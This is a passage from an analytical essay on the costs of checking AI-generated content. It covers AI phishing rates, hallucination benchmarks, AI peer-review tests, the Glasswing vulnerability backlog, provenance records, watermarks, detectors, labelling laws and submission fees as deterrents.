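The AI was no more persuasive than the experts, but it took far less human time. An expert who spends half an hour researching each target can write 16 emails in a working day, so criminals used to reserve this treatment for valuable targets. A model makes it practical to target everyone else too. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates could be quite different, and someone who clicks doesn't necessarily lose money. The rate was much lower in a 2025 test on older people, in which Reuters worked with Heiding to send AI-written phishing emails to 108 senior citizens who had volunteered. About 11% clicked.

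People used to recognise many phishing emails by their bad grammar. Security Affairs' *Google*, a summary of Google's findings from early 2026, reports that attackers now use models to remove such signs and to hold several rounds of friendly conversation before sending anything harmful. A recipient who can no longer judge a message by its style has to check where it came from. Calling a bank on the number printed on its card takes a few minutes, and few people will do that for every message.

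The security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam its filters caught in April 2025. The share was only 14% among emails that impersonate an executive or supplier to request a payment. These attacks are usually carefully targeted and can bring in large sums, so attackers had less to gain from writing them faster. The researchers found that AI-written spam was more formal and contained fewer errors but was no more urgent, which suggests that attackers were polishing their old methods rather than inventing new ones. The figures cover emails that the filters stopped, so they are weak evidence of how much money the senders made.

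Reported losses have risen steeply, though official totals do not measure how much AI contributed. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission received about as many fraud reports in 2024 as in 2023, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. This would fit scammers having become more convincing rather than more numerous, but it could also have other causes, such as the growth of investment scams, which cost each victim far more than most other frauds and often run for months before the victim suspects anything.

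## Will better models and AI checkers close the gap?

Careless users have an advantage because models make errors and checking takes time. Better AI could reduce both the errors and the checking time. More accurate models leave fewer errors to find, and models can also do the checking by looking up a paper's references, testing its calculations or searching for other reports of a surprising claim. The recipient can run these checks without the author's help.

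### How often models guess

Models have improved quickly on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's hard test of factual knowledge. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By autumn 2026 the best score was 54 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*), although the firm had by then removed questions that had become too easy.

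The firm calculates its hallucination rate, which shows how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer, as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November the firm's post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

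A rate of 59% means that the model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 40, it gets about 24 of the 100 wrong, not 59.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Those figures imply a hallucination rate near 69%, higher than Astra's. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined most of the rest. Leaving aside partly correct answers, about one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Carbon's.

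A careful user may well prefer Carbon, even though it answers fewer questions correctly, because fewer of its answers need correcting. A content farm that wants a finished article whether or not the facts are known has more use for a model that guesses.

The test covers difficult questions that models answer from memory, so it does not measure errors in ordinary use, where a model can often look things up. Other definitions of hallucination give very different figures. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed this to 2% about three hours later. Fortune (2026) found the change in archived copies of the post, which also lowered the previous model's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. The new model was clearly better by OpenAI's own measure, but none of these figures is comparable with Artificial Analysis's. Readers may also benefit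 less than the lower rates suggest, because users have less reason to check a more reliable model.

### If checking became cheap

In *LLM verification* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a checklist completed by several companies' models. It might show that each model found the facts accurate and the argument consistent. Mathematicians already use proof checkers this way, and programmers use tests. Cunningham advises people to ask a model for both an answer and a way to verify it. A tax return could come with a check against each tax rule, and a legal memo with a check of each citation.

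Others expect readers to rely more on authors' reputations, because there will be too much plausible work to read. Cunningham replies that AI models also make good referees, and are perhaps better at refereeing than at writing. Unknown authors would then benefit, because readers could judge their work directly. Cunningham sketches two models of this argument and calls them "very hasty".

In the first model, readers care about a work's quality but see only the sum of its quality and its polish. Better authors used to polish their work more, which made good work stand out. Once AI gives everybody's work a high polish, readers rely more on reputation. They rely on it less if AI instead lets them observe quality directly.

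The model needs another term to produce the first of these results, because if everyone's polish were equally high, readers could subtract it and see the quality exactly. Suppose a reader's impression also contains some random error, and that polish used to equal quality. The impression was then 2q plus the error, but once everyone has the same polish, it is q plus a constant plus the error. If reputation is a guide to q with the same amount of error, readers should have given their impression four times as much weight as reputation before, and should now weigh the two equally. If an AI checker measured q with half that error, readers should give it four times the weight of reputation.

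Employers on Freelancer.com relied more on reputation scores when AI made tailored proposals easy to write. They had no equally easy way to check who could do the job.

In Cunningham's second model, a user has several ideas and must pay to find out what each is worth. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $1,000. If a check costs $125, the user should stop at the first idea worth at least $500. The average gain, after paying for checks, is $375 with one idea to examine and $500 with ten. If a check costs only $5, the user should hold out for an idea worth at least $900, and the average gain is $495 with one idea and $872 with ten. Cheaper generation, which supplies more ideas, is therefore worth more to someone who can check them cheaply.

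A careless user who picks one of the ten ideas at random earns $500 on average. A careful user earns no more than that when checks are expensive, but over $370 more when they are cheap. This assumes that both users earn what their idea is really worth, which is not true of a content farm. Cheap checks do not help a content farm, and they hurt it only if readers or advertisers use them.

Cunningham expects reputation to remain important for facts that a checker cannot observe. A model can check whether the tap-water article is clear and consistent, but if the water company hasn't published its laboratory results, it can't check from the text whether a particular test took place.

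### Why better AI might not be enough

Ma, who proposed the blueprints for scientific papers, gives two reasons to doubt that better AI will solve the problem by itself. First, people don't have to use the best models. A paper mill can keep using a cheap one and skip the check as long as journals reward plausible papers. Second, generation scales more easily than verification. A better writing model lets one person produce many more papers, but a checker still has to examine each one and can't easily split a complex argument into parts to check separately.

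Ma adds that models do not automatically get better at criticism as they get better at writing. They can produce expert-level work without being able to critique it properly, and they do not reliably find errors in their own reasoning without outside feedback.

A model can draft fifty research papers in the few hours a careful reader may need for one. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that reviewers who fall behind start to check less carefully and eventually approve work without checking it. He therefore regards the usual arrangement, in which AI writes and people review, as unworkable. He shares Cunningham's hope for machine checking and proposes that AI do the reviewing too.

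### What AI reviewers catch

Researchers usually test AI reviewers by planting errors in real papers and counting how many the reviewers find. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 papers containing errors that undermined a key claim. GPT-5 identified 39% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. AI reviewers have mostly done better in later tests, though those tests used different errors.

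In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine learning preprints. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors in copies of their own papers. They then ran their checker on 2,500 published papers and had experts verify a sample of the mistakes it reported.

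Google tested its Paper Assistant Tool on real errors in papers that later needed a correction or retraction. The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing power on the difficult ones, and combines the results (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). It caught 90% of the errors, compared with 55% for a single request to the same underlying model.

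| Test | Errors | Share caught by the best system | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, machine learning | 60% | 17% of reported mistakes |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real, mathematics and computing | 90% | Not reported for this test |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% | Below 10% for most systems |
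| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% | Below 10% for most systems |

The choice of reviewer makes a large difference. Given the same one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught about 60% of the astrophysics errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12%. Two small open models trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3%. Using several good systems helps because they miss different errors. Together, the systems in Litvak's test caught 93 of the 100 errors.

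Misrepresented citations were especially hard to catch in astrophysics. The best system caught 47% of them, and no other caught more than 27%. The best system was also the only one that always had to retrieve and read the cited papers. The web-searching agent in *VEX-Bench* likewise depended on the sources it could reach.

The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. For one of them, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Formulaic papers based on public health surveys can also mislead by omission. An AI reviewer that is given only the manuscript may therefore approve the kind of paper that is easiest to mass-produce.

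Planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make, and Litvak used a model to match reviewers' comments to the errors, with a person only spot-checking the matches. But human review is not a very high standard. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Jayaram and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 23% of these papers, compared with the 35% expected if they had decided at random.

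### Who checks the checker

Running an AI reviewer is now cheap. In Litvak's test, general-purpose models cost between 0.4 and 40 cents a paper, while the specialist tool Refine.ink cost about $50. Two economics associations have announced that they will use Refine.ink's assessments when authors submit papers to their journals. Bianchi and colleagues' checker costs less than 50 cents a paper, so checking all 19,490 submissions to ICLR 2026 would cost under $10,000. This weakens Ma's argument about scale, because a conference can afford to check every paper even if the number keeps growing.

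People still have to decide which of the reported problems are real. Bianchi and colleagues' checker reported about five mistakes per paper, which a person could go through in 25 minutes at five minutes each. GPT-5.5, the best system in Litvak's test, made about 51 comments per paper. Going through those at the same speed would take more than four hours, about as long as an ordinary review. Some of the comments may have identified real problems that Litvak hadn't planted, but nobody checked whether they did.

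Running the model repeatedly can make this worse. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems per run, with a 10% chance that the list includes a critical error. After ten runs, a person may have to read 100 suggestions to find one critical error. Monperrus's warning about human reviewers therefore applies to the output of AI reviewers too.

Authors can sort real problems from false ones most easily because they already know the work. Google offered its tool to authors before the deadlines of two conferences, and it reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. At the machine learning conference ICML, 35% of authors who answered a survey said the tool had found a significant gap in their theory. Only 65% of respondents at ICML and 56% at STOC, a theoretical computing conference, considered its feedback mostly or entirely factual, but over 90% at each said they would use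 it again. Authors who answer a survey may be more enthusiastic than the rest, but these results suggest that AI checking already helps careful authors.

AI review can help deceptive authors too. A paper mill could spend 30 cents on a review, have a model correct the inconsistencies it finds, and repeat this until none are flagged, though the measurements would still be invented. Jayaram and colleagues warn that their own tool might hide obvious problems and make weak papers look stronger. A clean AI report would be weak evidence that the data are honest, because a mill can get one as easily as a careful author can. AI review would still be useful against careless authors, because correcting a genuine mistake improves the paper whatever the author's motives.

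Ma's point about people who use worse models or skip the check matters much less when the receiver runs the checker. A journal doesn't need to know which model an author used, and a reader who distrusts a checklist can run it again. But the receiver has to want to check, and the journals that printed invented references showed little interest in looking for them.

### Correct reports can also overwhelm people

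AI-generated security reports show that even a perfect checker would leave people with work to do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to find vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could exploit) in important software. On one academic test, models went from finding less than 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 to more than 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The company says that maintainers once received "mostly slop" from language models but now receive high-quality reports.

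The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) shows what had happened to its models' findings in open-source software by 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
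| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), it counted only the 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, alongside 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data, so it has an interest in criticising a rival source. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the reported flaws.

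Part of the backlog comes from checking reports. Anthropic warns that the findings it reported without outside review may include false alarms. By November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had made 34 of Anthropic's reports public. They had rejected 19, rated six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

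The outside firms, however, confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, and Anthropic had not yet had the capacity to report many of these to maintainers. The 94% also includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. In an earlier update on the project, Anthropic said the bottleneck was people's capacity to assess and report flaws and to "design and deploy patches".

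Suppose a volunteer maintainer has ten hours a week, and each flaw takes one hour to confirm and four to fix, so the volunteer can deal with two flaws a week. A perfect AI checker would save the hour of confirmation, but the volunteer could still deal with only two and a half. If 20 genuine reports arrive every week, the backlog grows by 17.5 instead of 18. Models can write fixes too, but maintainers still need to review them.

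Maintainers can do more good with the same hours if they know which flaws matter most. But models' severity ratings don't seem to help much. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%.

Senders can also do more work before they report a flaw. Cornelißen's own AI-assisted service reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, each with a reproducible demonstration, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The comparison with Glasswing is rough, because the service is much smaller and may have picked more responsive projects. Checking each finding also takes time, which limits how many reports the service can send.

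Delays could favour attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw. There is little sign of this so far among the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck tracked 442 public vulnerability records credited to Anthropic and knew of only two flaws that attackers had used. But the count covers only published flaws, and attackers can use similar models to find others.

Research journals could face a similar shortage even if AI eliminated every error. Ma accepts that someone must also judge whether a paper is new and important, and that this work grows with the number of submissions. An editor with room for 100 papers who receives 5,000 correct ones must reject 4,900. Authors who submit correct but trivial papers would avoid the work of finding something important to say, while editors would still have to spend time on each paper.

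## Can labels, watermarks and detectors change the balance?

Provenance measures show how someone made a piece of content or where it came from. Most don't distinguish an article its author checked carefully from one its author never read if both came from the same model. An editor with 5,000 manuscripts could save a lot of time by knowing which ones their authors had checked.

| Measure | What it can show | Who pays | How a deceptive user avoids it | Separates careful from careless AI use? |
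|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed record attached to a file | Who signed the file and whether it has changed since | Camera makers, software companies, publishers and platforms | Removes the record | No |
| Watermark hidden in AI output | That a certain company's model probably wrote or edited it | Model providers and whoever looks for the mark | Uses an unmarked model or rewrites the text | No |
| Detector | That a text resembles AI writing | Whoever screens, and people it wrongly accuses | Rewrites the text | No |
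| Label added by the publisher | That the publisher admits using AI | Publishers who comply and may lose readers' trust | Leaves it off | Only if checked content is exempt |

### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its white paper, C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of content and describes the system as opt-in.

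Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the town's flooded waterworks. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. If somebody adds dead fish to the picture, it no longer matches the stored hash. Editing software can add signed entries for its own changes, and an image generator can sign a record that identifies its output as synthetic.

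A deceptive user can discard the record. According to C2PA's own security notes, the standard offers no protection against complete removal. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) points out that taking a screenshot is enough to remove the record, and that some social media sites strip the data from every uploaded file.

Independent researchers have also questioned whether the records that survive are secure. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed the standard and its implementation. The team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, concluded that the current specifications do not achieve their security goals, and advised against relying on them yet for journalism or legal evidence.

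Platforms often fail to label AI content even when nobody is trying to hide it. In autumn 2025 the publication Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labelled 169. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled the most, at 67%, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. People who remove identifying marks, or use tools that don't add them, would presumably avoid labelling more often.

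Some of these failures occur because platforms look for different marks. Meta's image generator writes "AI-generated" into a standard metadata field that Instagram reads but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube do not, according to IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the field. Signed records are also still rare, appearing in only 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%) in the latest figures from IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*.

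### Watermarks in text and images

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. A model writes text by repeatedly picking the next token (a word or part of a word), and several choices are often equally good. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains that a watermark steers some of these choices in a way that software can later recognise.

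John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a simple version in 2023. Before each choice, a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens. The model then leans slightly towards green ones. A reader cannot see the difference, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, the test for a text with n tokens, G of them green, is

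z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

where z measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. A person who writes 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, usually give or take 7 or so. If the model raises the green share to 65%, the text contains 130 and z is 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

The evidence weakens quickly in short or rewritten text. A marked text of 50 tokens would typically have 33 green ones, but about one in 60 unmarked texts of that length would have at least that many. If someone rewrites half of the 200-token text, the expected green count falls to 115, which about one in 50 unmarked texts would reach. A watermark also requires the model to have a choice of wording, which it has when writing a warning about tap water but not when giving the water company's phone number.

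Google DeepMind's SynthID uses a more elaborate method for text, choosing tokens through a kind of tournament between candidates, with scores that depend on a secret key. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, the company reported testing it on almost 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and finding no meaningful difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. When Anthropic announced its own text watermark in August 2026, critics objected that steering a model's word choices must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the European code on marking AI content, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

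The code therefore exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Most of the tweets and comments that propagandists generate are shorter than that.

In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026. The mark costs users nothing, but it can appear even when Claude has only proofread or translated a person's own writing, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes. A researcher in Hanoi who wrote and checked every sentence, then had Claude correct the English, could get the same mark as a paper mill's client.

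The paper mill can avoid the watermark more easily than the researcher, who has no reason to try. Open models that people run on their own computers don't have to add one. The mill could also use an unmarked model to rewrite a marked article for a fraction of a cent. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer soon released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark. He objected to how the watermark works and said he did not want to help fraudsters.

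Readers also need a way to find the mark. Companies that sign the code must offer a detection tool, free in most cases. In August PPC Land noted that Anthropic had promised such a tool but not yet delivered it. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone who doesn't know which model wrote a text may have to try several companies' detectors.

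Watermarks are more dependable in images, which contain far more data than a short text. Google designed SynthID's image mark to survive screenshots, resizing and compression, and OpenAI agreed in May 2026 to add it to its own images, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. A watermark can also carry a reference number, so that if someone removes the signed record from a file, the number leads back to it. Young and colleagues consider this combination of watermark and signed record the most promising, though they expect sophisticated attackers to defeat it.

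### Detectors and innocent writers

Detectors look for unintended signs of AI writing. A developer trains a classifier on many human and AI texts until it can tell most of them apart. NewsGuard uses one to find content farms. Unlike a watermark, a detector needs no cooperation from the company that made the model, but it can wrongly flag text written entirely by a person.

Suppose a journal receives 10,000 submissions, of which 2,000 are AI-written, and its detector catches 90% of those. The number of people the journal wrongly accuses depends on the detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written texts it flags. The table also shows what happens if only 200 submissions are AI-written.

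| AI-written submissions | False-positive rate | AI-written texts flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.5% | 1,800 | 40 | 2% |
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 180 | 49 | 21% |
| 200 | 5% | 180 | 490 | 73% |

The same detector is therefore much less trustworthy where few people use AI. The best detectors can reach the lower error rate. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas compared three commercial detectors and an open-source one, and only Pangram's could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much of the AI text. Their results cover only the models and kinds of writing they tested, and detectors can miss the output of newer models, as happened with the website builder that He and Govindan tried.

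A detector's average error rate can hide much higher rates for some groups. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, though they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the TOEFL essays' vocabulary, the share flagged fell to 12%.

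The study was small and the detectors it tested are now old, so the 61% figure should not be applied to current products. But even a modest difference in false-positive rates matters. Suppose 2,000 of the journal's 8,000 human authors write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them and 0.5% of the others. That makes 100 second-language writers and 30 others, so a quarter of the authors receive 77% of the false flags.

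These numbers don't measure whether anyone checked the AI-written submissions. If writers had verified every claim in 1,000 of the 2,000, the detector would flag about 900 of those and about 900 of the rest. An editor who rejected everything flagged would lose about 900 verified submissions. The 200 or so that the detector missed would probably include those whose writers had tried hardest to disguise their use of AI.

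A detector is more useful to an editor who cares about authorship itself. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories in 2023 because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones, then reopened with what it considers an adequate way to identify them. In Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that any editor or technology can keep identifying generated stories. They think publications that want only human writing will have to rely on authors they trust. They also see nothing wrong with authors using AI to write in a second language if they disclose it, since wealthier researchers have always paid people for the same help.

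### How readers respond to labels

Labels can make people doubt accurate content. In two experiments with nearly 5,000 people in the US and the UK, published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi labelled some news headlines as AI-generated. Participants rated these headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether or not they were true and whether a person or a model had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and arose mainly because people assumed that AI had written the whole article without human help. A newspaper that labels its AI-assisted articles would therefore lose some trust even if it had checked them.

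A label may do less to protect people from persuasion. In a 2025 study by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Most of those who saw an AI label believed it, but the arguments changed their views about as much as they changed other participants' views. Participants may have judged the arguments on their merits, so the result does not show that labels fail to expose false claims. But it does give propagandists less reason to worry that a label will make their arguments less persuasive.

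Labels can also make unlabelled content seem more trustworthy. The best evidence concerns fact-checkers' warnings rather than AI labels. In a 2020 paper, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people would consider sharing 29.8% of false stories when no stories carried warnings. When some carried warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1% of the false stories with a warning and 36.2% of those without one. If these rates stayed the same at any level of coverage, warnings would reduce the overall sharing of false stories only if they covered at least 32% of them. At Instagram's labelling rate of one in seven, sharing would rise to about 33%. The rise would probably be smaller in practice, since people who rarely see a warning have less reason to treat its absence as a sign that a story is true.

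Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025 that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in 13 experiments, which covered people such as teachers, job applicants and designers. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use of AI. Suppose an author loses 10 points of trust by disclosing and 20 by being exposed. The author then does better to stay silent unless the chance of exposure is above 50%. A careless author who stays silent and is not exposed loses nothing, while a careful author who discloses loses 10 points.

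### What the law requires

Several governments now require marks or labels.

| Law | Main duties | In force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Companies that provide generative AI mark its output in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Professional users label deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that nobody has reviewed | 2 August 2026 |
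| China's labelling measures | AI services add visible labels and hidden metadata, and platforms check what people upload | 1 September 2025 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large providers put hidden marks in AI images, video and audio, and offer visible labels and a detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Large platforms keep signed records and show them to users | January 2027 |
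| California's AI Transparency Act | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders let users add a signed record | January 2028 |

The EU left most of these transparency duties on schedule when it amended the AI Act in July 2026. The amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027. For transparency, it added only the short delay for marking by older systems (law firm Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). That delay ended on 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026), so there has been little time for enforcement.

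The EU's exemption for reviewed text is the one rule here that separates careful from careless AI use. A publisher doesn't have to label an AI-written article if a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. In guidelines adopted in July, the European Commission (2026) calls fact-checking "a minimum requirement" of that review. Neither a spelling check nor a review by another AI system is enough. The newspaper editor who spent a morning checking the tap-water article could publish it without a label, but the content farm would have to label articles nobody there had read.

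The editor therefore avoids the loss of trust that Altay and Gilardi measured, while the farm has to accept that loss or break the law. If regulators suspect the farm, they have to find out whether a review took place. Publishers that sign the code must document their reviews, but a model can generate convincing records of reviews that never happened. Under the guidelines, academic peer review counts as human review, even though journals let most invented references through.

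The fines are unlikely to deter a small content farm. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, so a farm that takes in €300,000 a year risks at most €9,000 per fine. If it publishes 10,000 articles a year, checking each one for half an hour at €20 an hour would cost €100,000. Labelling them would take almost no labour, but if the labels drove away more than 3% of visitors, the farm would lose more than the fine. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whom Uuk cites, points to evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that content is AI-generated. A farm would therefore have little financial reason to obey unless regulators fined it repeatedly or could shut it down.

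The labelling rule does not cover many deceptive users. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the rule does not apply to personal, non-professional use, even when somebody spreads a deepfake on social media. Private messages do not count as published text, so the rule also does not cover most of what a romance scammer writes. Scammers who already break fraud laws would probably ignore a labelling rule too.

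China's rules give platforms a larger role. If an uploaded file contains the hidden metadata, the platform must label it as AI-generated. If the metadata is missing, the platform labels the file as possibly AI-generated when the user declares it to be AI-made, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform itself finds traces of AI. AI services may supply output without a visible label to users who ask for it and accept responsibility, but they must keep a log of these requests for at least six months. In early 2026 the internet regulator announced action against thousands of accounts over unlabelled AI content. The rules apply to AI content whether or not anyone has checked it, so they do not reward careful users.

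California's law does not cover text, so it excludes content farms' articles, fabricated papers and most phishing emails. It also requires providers to make hidden marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as is technically feasible. Young and colleagues think permanent marks cannot be achieved today, because amateurs can remove visible marks and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones.

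### Marking what is genuine

Deceptive users have good reason to avoid a mark that identifies their material as AI-generated, while honest photographers and news agencies want people to recognise their work. A signed record for authentic material requires effort only from people who benefit from it, and a forger cannot reproduce the signature without the secret key. It therefore meets Spence's condition that a useful signal must be much easier for good senders to produce than for bad ones.

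Young and colleagues expect attention to shift from labelling synthetic media to certifying authentic media, and some companies are moving in this direction. Newer cameras and phones can sign a picture as they take it. According to The Verge Today, Google announced in May 2026 that Meta would begin to tag camera-captured photographs on Instagram.

If only one image in 450 has a signed record, a reader who distrusted every image without one would reject nearly every genuine photograph. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of a record can count against content. This would hurt people with older phones, and witnesses who leave out the record because it might identify them. Signing also does little for ordinary text, because a paragraph copied into a message can't hold a signed record, although a PDF can.

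Attackers can also use the system to discredit genuine photographs. Young and colleagues describe how someone could feed a real photograph into an image generator, get a near-identical synthetic copy and show that software correctly identifies the copy as AI-made. Viewers may conclude that the original was fake too. The photographer's best answer is a signature on the original, made before the dispute begins.

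Even a perfect signature proves only who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. Someone can post a genuine, signed picture of last year's flood with a caption that dates it to this morning. The signed record might show the real date, but only to readers who open it. A laboratory could also sign an invented result, and a content farm could sign every article it publishes without reading it. Credentials that prove a real person runs an account don't show that its content is accurate either, because real people also publish unchecked articles.

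Readers still have to decide whether to trust the signer, which favours established names over careful newcomers. People can also buy an established publication's name, as Brown Brothers Media did, and could then keep signing articles with it.

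## Which fees, limits and penalties would change the balance?

Labels and watermarks barely change how much effort or money it takes to send something unchecked. Friction measures increase it directly. A journal that charges $50 per submission doesn't need to know how an author wrote a paper or whether anybody checked it. The fee works if it deters careless authors but not careful ones.

A good fee therefore has to satisfy

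average gain from a bad submission < fee < average value of a good one to its sender

where each average is the payoff from success multiplied by the chance of success. The generation cost used to do part of the fee's work, but it is now close to zero.

Suppose a spammer earns $50 from one message in every 100,000. Each message earns an average of a twentieth of a cent, so postage of a tenth of a cent would stop the spam, while someone who sends 40 emails a day would pay 4 cents a day. Real spam can be worth even less. In 2008 Chris Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a network of hijacked computers and tracked nearly 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, so postage of a thousandth of a cent per message would have wiped out the income.

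Deterring scams would take higher postage. In the earlier example of a million scam emails, a scammer whose model answered the replies made $39,000, or 3.9 cents per email. Postage would have to exceed that to make the scam unprofitable, and at that rate a person who sends 40 emails a day would pay almost $600 a year.

A submission fee high enough to stop a paper mill can also deter honest authors. If a mill earns $1,000 per accepted paper, a $100 fee stops it only if journals accept fewer than one in ten of its manuscripts. If they accept one in five, the fee has to exceed $200. Some mills earn more than $1,000 per paper. In 2022 *Science* reported that a Russian website was selling places in author lists for up to $5,000 each. A paper with five places sold at an average of $1,000 would bring in $5,000, and if journals still accepted one in five, the fee would have to exceed $1,000. Many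 honest authors without a grant would stop submitting at a much lower fee.

Better screening lowers the fee a journal needs. If editors halve the mill's acceptance rate, they can halve the fee too.

### Postage and deposits

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email senders spend computing time, rather than money, on each message. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle that depends on the message and the recipient, so a solution can't be reused for other emails. The recipient's computer can check the answer almost instantly. Most of the work therefore falls on the sender, whereas with AI-generated text it falls on whoever checks it.

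If the puzzle takes ten seconds to solve for each message, one computer can send 8,640 messages a day. That is more than enough for a person, but a spammer would need 116 computers to send a million messages in a day.

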